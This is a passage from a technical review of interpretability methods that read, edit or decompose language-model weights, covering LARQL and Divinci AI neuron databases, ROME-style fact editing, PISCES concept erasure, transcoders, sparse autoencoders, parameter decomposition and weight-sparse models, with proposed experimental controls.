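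To show that the edit is precise, Divinci AI reports that the model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, associates France with wine and fashion, and links Seoul to South Korea. An edit with no effect on the model's answers would also pass these checks. The chart plots the same prompts as gate scores, so it's unclear whether the answers are generated text. The explanation for Seoul is inconsistent, because Divinci AI says that "Seoul" is in the feature's token list because sentences about Seoul share the feature's direction, but also that the fact about Seoul survived because it has a different direction in a different layer.

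Perplexity rose by 0.02 percent on 1,024 tokens of Wikipedia text, which is equivalent to making one token in the passage about 19 percent less likely. Unless predicting the passage requires knowing the capital of France, the increase would be about the same whether or not the deletion worked.

### Inserting "Atlantis"

LARQL's own demonstration does measure the model's output. It inserts Poseidon as the capital of Atlantis into Gemma 3 4B, writes the change into the weights and then runs the model in a new session. The README of Divinci AI's LARQL fork gives two results:

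| Prompt | Top token | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Atlantis is" | "Pose" | 56.91% |
| "The capital of France is" | "Paris" | 67.34% |

"Pose" is the first token of "Poseidon", so the insertion worked on this prompt. The README describes the France result as "neighbour preserved", and "Paris" is still the top answer, but we can't tell how much the insertion affected it without its probability before the edit. The pre-edit probability of "Pose" is also missing, and it may not have been near zero, since Poseidon is the patron god of Atlantis in Plato's story.

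The same README's opening example gives "Paris" a probability of 97.91 percent. That isn't the missing baseline, because the example comes after a different insertion, which gives a man named John Coyle a home in Colchester. The two examples may also have used different versions of LARQL or different numerical precision. Still, an unrelated insertion probably has little effect on the France prompt, so the unedited model may well have given "Paris" close to 98 percent. If so, the Atlantis edit had a large side effect, cutting the odds of "Paris" from about 47 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Running the France prompt on the unedited model would provide the actual baseline.

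*LLMs Are Databases* (2026), a written summary of a video by Hay, gives different figures for the same insertion, with 99.98 percent for Poseidon and 81 percent for Paris. If the two runs differed only in edit strength, the stronger edit should have damaged Paris more, but it damaged it less. So something else about the setup must have changed.

The summary also explains how the insertion works:

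1. LARQL runs a prompt about the capital of Atlantis and records the residual stream at layer 26.
2. It builds a gate row that points in the direction of this recorded stream, and a down column that points towards "Poseidon".
3. It writes the new neuron into a free slot.
4. It adjusts the strength until the model answers "Poseidon" but doesn't also give that answer for France.

The last step makes the France prompt a weaker test. If LARQL set the strength to keep "Paris" on top, that result was expected. Prompts not used in the adjustment, such as prompts about the capitals of Japan or Peru, would be more informative.

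The first step requires a forward pass. Unlike a browsing query, the insertion starts from the actual residual stream, presumably because a gate row built from a word's embedding wouldn't reliably activate in layer 26.

The demonstration is good evidence that someone can build a neuron that makes the model give a chosen answer, but not of how the model stores facts it learned in training, because LARQL wrote this neuron itself. Hay seems to agree that single entries have limits. In *LLMs Are Databases*, he says that "One feature can't tell you what the capital of France is" and gives the example of a feature in layer 26 that responds to Australia, Italy, Germany and Spain. Deleting that feature to remove a fact about Italy would probably affect the other three countries.

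### Where a fact is and where an edit works

The ROME paper gave stronger evidence for where facts are stored. Its method, causal tracing, first adds noise to the subject's embedding so that the model no longer answers "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower. It then restores the original activations at one token position in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. On average, restoring the feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the model had the largest effect at the last token of the subject. Edits in those layers worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

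In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this inference, mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact and layer, they compared the causal tracing result with the success of an edit to that layer, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little effect. The researchers also tried several variants of the editing task that were closer to what tracing measures. Tracing helped predict success in only one of them, and only slightly.

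Causal tracing is a search for activations that carry the original answer, whereas an edit has to be made where a new answer can reach the output. An edit that changes the activations at "Tower" has to do so before attention heads in later layers read from that position. This would explain why some layers are good for editing regardless of which fact is edited.

Hase and colleagues' result shows that a successful edit can't confirm where a fact is stored, though facts may still have a location. The result concerns whole layers, and inferring location from an edit is even less secure for a single neuron, since a layer contains thousands of them.

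ROME's edits were also narrower than they first looked. After the edit, GPT-2 places the Eiffel Tower in Rome if the prompt names the tower. If the prompt asks about a famous tower in Rome without naming it, the model answers as it did before the edit. An edit to the model's answer about what cheese is made from had no effect on "fromage", the French word, but it did affect some kinds of cheese, such as cheddar. Some edits spread to unrelated text. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, the model continued "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". These examples suggest that an edit attaches a new output to certain activations without revising the model's knowledge of the subject.

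Later methods have removed some of these limits. ROME could make only about ten edits before the model deteriorated. MEMIT, by the same group, spreads its changes over several layers and can make thousands. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that a sample of other facts doesn't use. Both methods still optimise the weights to produce a chosen answer, so a successful edit is no better evidence of where the old answer came from than it was with ROME.

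### Erasing whole concepts

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) make weight edits that depend more on identifying the right directions. Their method, PISCES, is designed to erase a concept, such as golf or Harry Potter, from a model. They don't delete whole neurons, because they assume that one down column can mix several concepts and that one concept can be spread over many columns.

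PISCES takes sparse autoencoders that other researchers have trained on the outputs of feed-forward layers, and applies them to the down columns themselves. The justification is that a layer's output is a weighted sum of its down columns. A single column is still an unusual input for a network trained on complete outputs, so this works only approximately. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Project each of the autoencoder's features onto the vocabulary, keep those whose top or bottom tokens mostly concern the concept, and check them by hand.
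2. Find the down columns that contain these features most strongly.
3. In those columns, set the features to negative values, rebuild the columns and put them back into the model.

Training the autoencoders requires activations, but the later steps use only weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested the edited models on generated text. For each of eleven concepts, they asked 50 questions about the concept and further questions about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the concept was Harry Potter. They also fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, after removing passages with answers to the test questions, to see whether the knowledge would return. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods based on fine-tuning, ELM and RMU. All figures are percentages of the original model's score:

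| Model and method | Concept questions | Similar topics | Concept questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
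| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

A good method has low values in the first and last columns and high values in the middle one. PISCES is best in all three columns for both models, but on Llama its lead over RMU is within the margin of error in the first two columns and clear only in the last. The preprint reports a gain in robustness of up to 38 percentage points, and the conference abstract by Gur-Arieh and colleagues reports up to 41. On Gemma, MEMIT was about as robust as PISCES, but it badly damaged the model, whose score on a general knowledge test fell to 57 percent of the original, compared with 97 percent for PISCES.

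Even with PISCES, the models regained much of the erased knowledge after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning text didn't contain the answers, so that knowledge must have survived somewhere in the weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that they edited only feed-forward layers and that attention heads may store knowledge too.

On Gemma, Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated how well the chosen features matched each concept, using the features' projected tokens as labels. The better the match, the less well the edited model could answer questions about the concept (a correlation of −0.72 across eleven concepts). Erasure worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, for which they found no clear features. This is the most relevant result for databases because the label predicts how large the effect of an edit will be, though the size of the correlation is uncertain with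 only eleven concepts.

### Controls for a convincing test

Suppose someone repeats the deletion of feature 11179 and finds that "Paris" drops from 98 to 60 percent after "The capital of France is". Several explanations would fit, and each calls for its own control:

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support "France → Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to this wording | Paraphrases, such as "France's seat of government is in" | "Paris" drops here too |
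| The neuron concerns capitals in general | Neighbouring facts, such as the capitals of Spain and Japan | Other capitals stay the same |
| Any change of this size does damage | Random neurons, with edits of equal norm | "Paris" drops much less |
| The example is a lucky one | Several facts, chosen by a fixed rule | Most deletions work |

The random neurons have equal norm, so the total change to the matrix is the same size for each. If the drop for the target is larger than for each of 99 random neurons, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. But most random neurons are probably almost inactive on the prompt, so switching them off does almost nothing. A stricter control uses neurons that are about as active on the prompt as the target and write a vector of similar length, but selecting them requires a forward pass.

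Testing several facts chosen by a fixed rule matters because a database makes it easy to search for impressive cases, and a reader can't tell whether a single success was the first attempt or the fiftieth. Divinci AI concedes that "The clean cases are the easy cases" and that broader concepts need larger edits. LARQL's developers tested ten inserted facts, and the model retrieved all ten. An equivalent test for deletion would remove the top entry for each of 50 countries and report every result.

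It also helps to write down the effect expected from the weights before making the edit. When the neuron's activation is positive, deleting it should lower the scores of the tokens its down column promotes and raise the scores of those it suppresses. Based on the token list for feature 11179, the deletion should lower the score of "capital" after "Paris is the" and have little direct effect on "Paris" in the test prompt. If only the score of "Paris" fell, the edit would have changed the fact but also shown that the database entry was wrong.

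Researchers who edit a fact should also test what follows from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also change its answer about which river is nearby. Editing methods often fail such tests. An edit that fails can still be useful as an experiment, but the failure rules out the claim that the edited weights contain all the information the model uses about the tower's location.

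### What a failed edit shows

If the model still answers "Paris" after the deletion, the neuron may still have contributed to that answer. Suppose "Paris" has a score of 20, including 5 from the neuron, and the runner-up has 12. Without the neuron, "Paris" drops to 15 but still has the highest score. If these are the only two candidates, its probability falls from 99.97 to 95 percent. A test that checks only the top answer would miss this effect, so it is better to record the difference between the two scores, which falls from 8 to 3.

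The change in the score can also be smaller than the neuron's own contribution, because later layers respond to what the neuron wrote. According to Gerstner and Schütze, late neurons tend to remove directions that are already in the residual stream. Suppose the stream has 30 units in the direction of "Paris" and later neurons remove 40 percent of that, which leaves 18. Deleting a neuron that adds 10 of the 30 units leaves 20, which the later neurons reduce to 12. The final score falls by 6 instead of 10.

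If two neurons can each produce the answer without the other, deleting either one has no effect, and only deleting both changes the answer. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. When deleting a neuron has no effect, the model doesn't need it on that prompt while everything else is intact, but the neuron may still play a role and its database label may still be right.

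Deleting neurons in groups can reveal this kind of redundancy, but there are too many groups to try them all. A single layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore about 52 million pairs. Researchers need a way to choose candidates, such as measuring how much each neuron adds to the score of "Paris" during a forward pass.

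## Methods that combine weights with activations or train readable weights

Activation data can show which database entries are worth testing, and researchers have also used it to find better entries. The architecture determines the neurons and linear algebra determines the singular vectors, so neither necessarily matches anything the model uses. The three main alternatives are to learn features from activations and then read the connections between them from the weights, to split the weights into pieces according to which pieces the model needs on real text, or to train a new model in which most weights are zero.

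### Transcoders

Transcoders, the networks that imitate a feed-forward layer, take the layer's input x and predict its output from a few active features:

```
a = act(W_enc x + b_enc)        FFN(x) ≈ W_dec a + b_dec
```

Like a neuron, each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream with an encoder vector and writes to it with a decoder vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same form as a transcoder but reconstructs its own input.

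Leaving out normalisation, an earlier feature j directly adds the following to the input of a later feature i:

```
a_j · (dec_j · enc_i)
```

The dot product in brackets never changes, so a database can store it. If the dot product is 6, feature j adds 3 on a token where its activation is 0.5 and nothing on a token where it is inactive. The formula doesn't cover what attention heads bring in from other tokens.

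Many stored connections are misleading, partly because of interference weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite an earlier study that averaged the contributions over a dataset and often got connection strengths very different from the raw ones. For their own method, WeightLens, they assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. They also assume that a token that really characterises a feature will activate it in any context. WeightLens labels the features layer by layer:

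1. It projects the encoder vector onto the token embeddings and keeps the outliers, which are tokens with scores at least 4.5 standard deviations from the average (4 for GPT-2).
2. It looks for features in earlier layers whose connection to this one is at least three standard deviations from the average, and adds the tokens from their labels.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

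The second step gives the layer 20 feature for "all", whose embedding matches are misleading, tokens from the layer 18 feature that feeds it. But the threshold is low. Gemma 2 2B's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so if connection strengths followed a bell curve, about 22 features in each earlier layer would pass by chance. The forward pass in the third step therefore does much of the filtering. For example, it removed tokens that a feature for insects living on plants had received from a feature about FAQ pages.

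The same check can remove correct tokens. One layer 3 feature is active on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. It is strongly connected to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but WeightLens drops both words because neither activates the layer 3 feature on its own. WeightLens keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but doesn't help a reader see that the feature relates to plotting.

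### How good the weight-based labels are

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens's weight-based labels with two sets of activation-based labels, including Neuronpedia's, on about 250 features per layer. A language model wrote texts from each label and judged which natural texts matched it. The weight-based labels were at least as good for producing texts that activate the feature and for predicting which natural texts activate it more strongly. The activation-based labels did better on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on texts that fit the label. Weight-based labels thus tend to describe some of a feature's uses correctly and miss others.

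The comparison probably involves the easier features, because WeightLens found no valid label for most features in Gemma 2 2B. Activation-based labels were also poor for the features WeightLens couldn't label. Gemma's layer 12 had the fewest labels because most of its features depend on context. All methods did badly at predicting how a feature affects the model's output. The researchers suggest this is because removing one feature rarely changes much.

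Their second method, CircuitLens, uses activations to label the context-dependent features. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature through attention and which later words the feature helped produce. One layer 21 feature activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases like "the basis of". A vocabulary projection can list tokens such as "basis", but it can't show that the model writes them as a phrase over several steps.

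CircuitLens needs a corpus of 24 million tokens and about eight GPU-hours per 1,000 features. At that rate, labelling all roughly 426,000 transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. Unlike WeightLens, CircuitLens also relies on a language model to write the labels.

### Reading sparse-autoencoder features from weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret SAE features without a corpus. They compare each feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings and its decoder vector with the output matrix, as others do for neurons. They also pass the decoder vector through the query and key matrices of the next attention layer.

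They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. Using the output matrix, they classify 24 percent of features as semantic in Gemma 2 2B, 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 21 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs. For the 9B model, the share ranges from 10 percent with the strictest settings they tried to 51 percent with the loosest.

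The pattern across layers is more stable. In Gemma, which uses the same matrix for embeddings and output, semantic features are most common in the first and last layers. Llama uses separate matrices, and its early features match the embeddings while its late features match the output matrix, with little overlap between the two groups. If neurons follow the same pattern, a database of a model like Llama should rely on input tokens in the early layers and output tokens in the late ones.

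Liu and Deng checked their predictions by removing single features during a forward pass. In 16 tests across the layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1. Removing a non-semantic feature active on the same token changed that score by about 0.1 or less. The difference is partly by construction, because only the semantic feature's decoder vector points towards the measured token. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary is a fairer measure, and it was 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic features and at most 0.005 for the others.

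However, they matched the two features by decoder vector length, while the amount removed also depends on how active each feature is. They tested the semantic feature on a prompt from Neuronpedia where it is most active, but the comparison feature only had to be active there. Some of the difference may therefore come from removing a larger vector for the semantic feature.

The attention results fill a gap in neuron databases. If one feature's query vector has a large dot product with another's key vector, a token with the first feature should attend to a token with the second. The researchers used these dot products to find features that direct attention to a few others. In the median pair of each test, removing one of these features changed the attention from its position by at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature did. The matching problem applies here too. The removal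 tests don't cover the encoder's match with the embeddings, because removing a feature tests only what it writes.

In both *Circuit Insights* and this study, labelling needs little or no text, but training the dictionaries took large amounts of activation data. The dictionaries also only approximate the model, so they have no entry for whatever a transcoder or SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

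A transcoder replaces a layer with different weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into a sum of pieces, usually of rank one. The method resembles SVD, but the pieces don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so researchers choose one by testing which pieces they can remove on each input.

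The matrix M from the section on singular vectors shows why this can separate features that SVD mixes. M reads f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the next layer ignores any output below 0.7. For the input f1, the output is (1, 0.6), so only the first entry counts. Here is what remains when we keep just one piece:

| Decomposition | Piece kept | Output for f1 | Entries above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
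| By feature | Reads f1 | (1, 0) | First, as before |
| By feature | Reads f2 | (0, 0.6) | None |
| SVD | First | (0.8, 0.8) | Both |
| SVD | Second | (0.2, −0.2) | None |

The model needs only one piece if the pieces match features, but it needs both if they are singular pieces. A method that minimizes the number of necessary pieces would therefore select the ones that match features, but only if it uses information about how later layers react and which inputs occur.

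In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire applied this idea to a whole language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on two methods from 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition demonstrated the approach on toy models, but it stored each piece as a vector over all the model's parameters, which would take too much memory for a large model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition instead used rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested them by weakening random combinations.

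In VPD, a separate network predicts how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a strength anywhere between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay intact, while one with importance 0 can have any strength. The training objective has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random strengths | Changes in the model's predictions when the strengths are random |
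| Adversarial strengths | The same changes when an optimiser picks the most damaging strengths |
| Importance | The total importance of all pieces at each token |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important at many tokens |
| Remainder | The difference between each matrix and the sum of its pieces |

The first two terms test unimportant pieces in many combinations because pieces can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the score, so VPD should mark both as important. The frequency term discourages a single piece from serving two unrelated purposes, such as one when its dot product with the input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative.

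Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings. VPD had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and on average 205 were important at any one token. The number in use stayed about the same when they varied the number available from half to four times the standard amount, whereas transcoders use more features whenever their dictionary is larger. VPD's stable count is an advantage for a database, because the database's size then depends on the model and not on a setting.

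The pieces match the original model less well. The original model's loss (average prediction error) is 2.71, and all the pieces together give 2.72. With only the pieces that VPD marks as important, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original model reached after 12 percent of its training. An optimiser given 20 steps to find damaging strengths for the pieces produced a KL divergence of 0.83, and one given 160 steps produced 25.3. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67.2. Some pieces that VPD marks as unimportant must therefore matter in certain combinations. The researchers argue that a good decomposition doesn't need to withstand every such attack, but they don't claim that this one is robust enough.

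VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active pieces. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both with the same objectives, although VPD did better than the transcoders on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

VPD also works on attention layers, where most pieces spanned several heads. A database that lists attention heads separately would split these pieces. The researchers multiplied the vectors of query and key pieces to find which ones interact. This calculation is almost weight-only, but it still required text to determine each piece's usual sign, which the weights leave arbitrary.

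### Linking the pieces to activations

VPD judges pieces mainly by the model's final predictions, which gives it little information about a matrix deep inside a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, add a more direct signal. In their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), a sparse encoder reads the residual stream and decides which pieces are active at each token. Each piece c reads a direction v_c and writes a direction u_c. Training minimises two errors together:

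```
| W x − sum over active c of (v_c · x) u_c |²   +   λ · | r − r' |²
```

The first term compares the active pieces with the real output of the matrix W. In the second term, r is the residual stream and r' is the encoder's reconstruction of it from the same active entries. Together, the two terms link each piece of the matrix to one activation feature. PISCES similarly used features trained on activations to edit weights, but it didn't learn new pieces of a matrix.

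Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, using 2 billion tokens of text and an average of 32 active pieces per token. They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder adapted to a single matrix. In one test, a language model saw four texts on which a piece is active and one from another piece, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing gives 20 percent. In another test, the researchers picked a feature from an independent SAE, removed the pieces that affect it most from the weights, and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. The table gives this figure as a multiple of the result for random pieces:

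| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Odd one out, transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Odd one out, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Targeted edit, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Targeted edit, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Targeted edit, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD scores well above VPD on all three models, but its advantage over the transcoder is less consistent. Even the 6.7 for Qwen3 overstates that advantage, because ASPD scores 0.053 and the transcoder 0.050 before the scores are divided by the results for random pieces. The gap in the table arises because removing random ASPD pieces has less targeted effects than removing random transcoder pieces.

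The test also puts VPD at a disadvantage, because Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose all of a model's matrices together. Adding ASPD's first error term to VPD raised VPD's score in the odd-one-out test by only two to six points. ASPD and the transcoder are both linked to activation features, which may matter more than comparing outputs at each matrix.

ASPD's pieces only have to reproduce the original matrix's output on typical text, with the encoder switching them on and off. ASPD drops the requirement that they sum to the matrix. Subtracting a piece from the matrix affects every token, including those where the encoder had switched the piece off. This may cause some of the side effects in the editing test.

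In a case study, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the known mechanism for indirect object identification. They found pieces for repeated names in one head and for the token after a name in another, and both send information to a third head, 8.6. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from head 8.6 largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. They concede that some pieces are too coarse. One responds to any token that follows a name, but the task depends on the token that follows a particular name, such as "John". They applied ASPD to only one of Qwen3 8B's roughly 250 matrices, so the method hasn't yet produced a database for a model of that size.

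### Models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a model whose weights are easier to read, instead of looking for a better way to split up existing weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

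The researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact sharply reduced performance on the task.

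The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in total, so Gao and colleagues think someone could work out what this circuit does without any examples of the task. That would be close to weight-only analysis, although a reader would still need activations to learn what the neurons respond to.

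Other circuits are harder to trace. One determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, and its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Smaller parts that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. The researchers still understood the circuit well enough to predict a new failure. It measures nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding text, so a very long list should weaken the signal. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a label that fits the examples used to write it.

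Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

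The method also doesn't explain the weights of a model that already exists. To address this, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the other type. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. Even if the translation worked perfectly, the readable connections would still be in the sparse model.

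### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits show what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many single weights have one short description that holds across all of a model's usual text. They set a feed-forward weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, for example "the token is a number between 200 and 299".

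To test a function, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the function applies. This had to restore at least 75 percent of the lost accuracy, while switching the weight on only everywhere else could restore at most 25 percent. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the function applies lowers the loss by 0.0008, the function passes the first test. A function that always applies would also pass this test but gives no information about the weight, so the researchers rejected any function that covered more than half of the text.

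They applied this to a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model:

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
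| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two story models make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and differ mainly in sparsity. The gap between them widens when the weights are tested on new text. On the original text, the dense model appears to have more than half as many interpretable weights as the sparse one, but on the strictest measure it has less than a sixth as many.

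Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable description, though many of these have almost no measurable effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with larger effects pass the strictest test. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim take the low rates in dense models as confirmation that individual weights are the wrong unit there, which is the reason for decomposing them.

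### Comparing the methods

Weight-only databases cover much larger models than the other methods do, because a program can copy neurons or compute singular vectors without any training, while the other methods involve training on data. Several of the largest models in the table below have only a few entries or one decomposed matrix, so model size alone doesn't show how much of a model was analyzed.

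| Entry | Data needed | Validation | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (LARQL) | None for gate scores and tokens, probably activations for relation names | Forward pass matches other software, but no such check for DESCRIBE | GPT-OSS 120B, with noisy results |
| Singular vector (Divinci AI) | None | No labels to test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than 1.5 trillion parameters |
| Transcoder feature (Golimblevskaia and colleagues) | Activations to train the transcoder, then single-token forward passes | Texts written from the labels | Gemma 2 2B |
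| SAE feature (Liu and Deng) | Activations to train the SAE | Removing features on prompts where they are active | Gemma 2 9B |
| Piece of a matrix, VPD (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Text and the model's predictions | Random and adversarial removal, odd-one-out test | 67 million parameters |
| Piece of a matrix, ASPD (Cao and colleagues) | Activations on 2 billion tokens | Odd-one-out test, targeted edits | Qwen3 8B for one matrix, GPT-2 small for all |
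| Circuit in a sparse model (Gao and colleagues) | Text to train the model, examples of each task | Removing the circuit or everything else, predicting failures | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Single weight (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) | Text and two forward passes per weight, then more for each description | Ten new samples of text | Pythia-70M |
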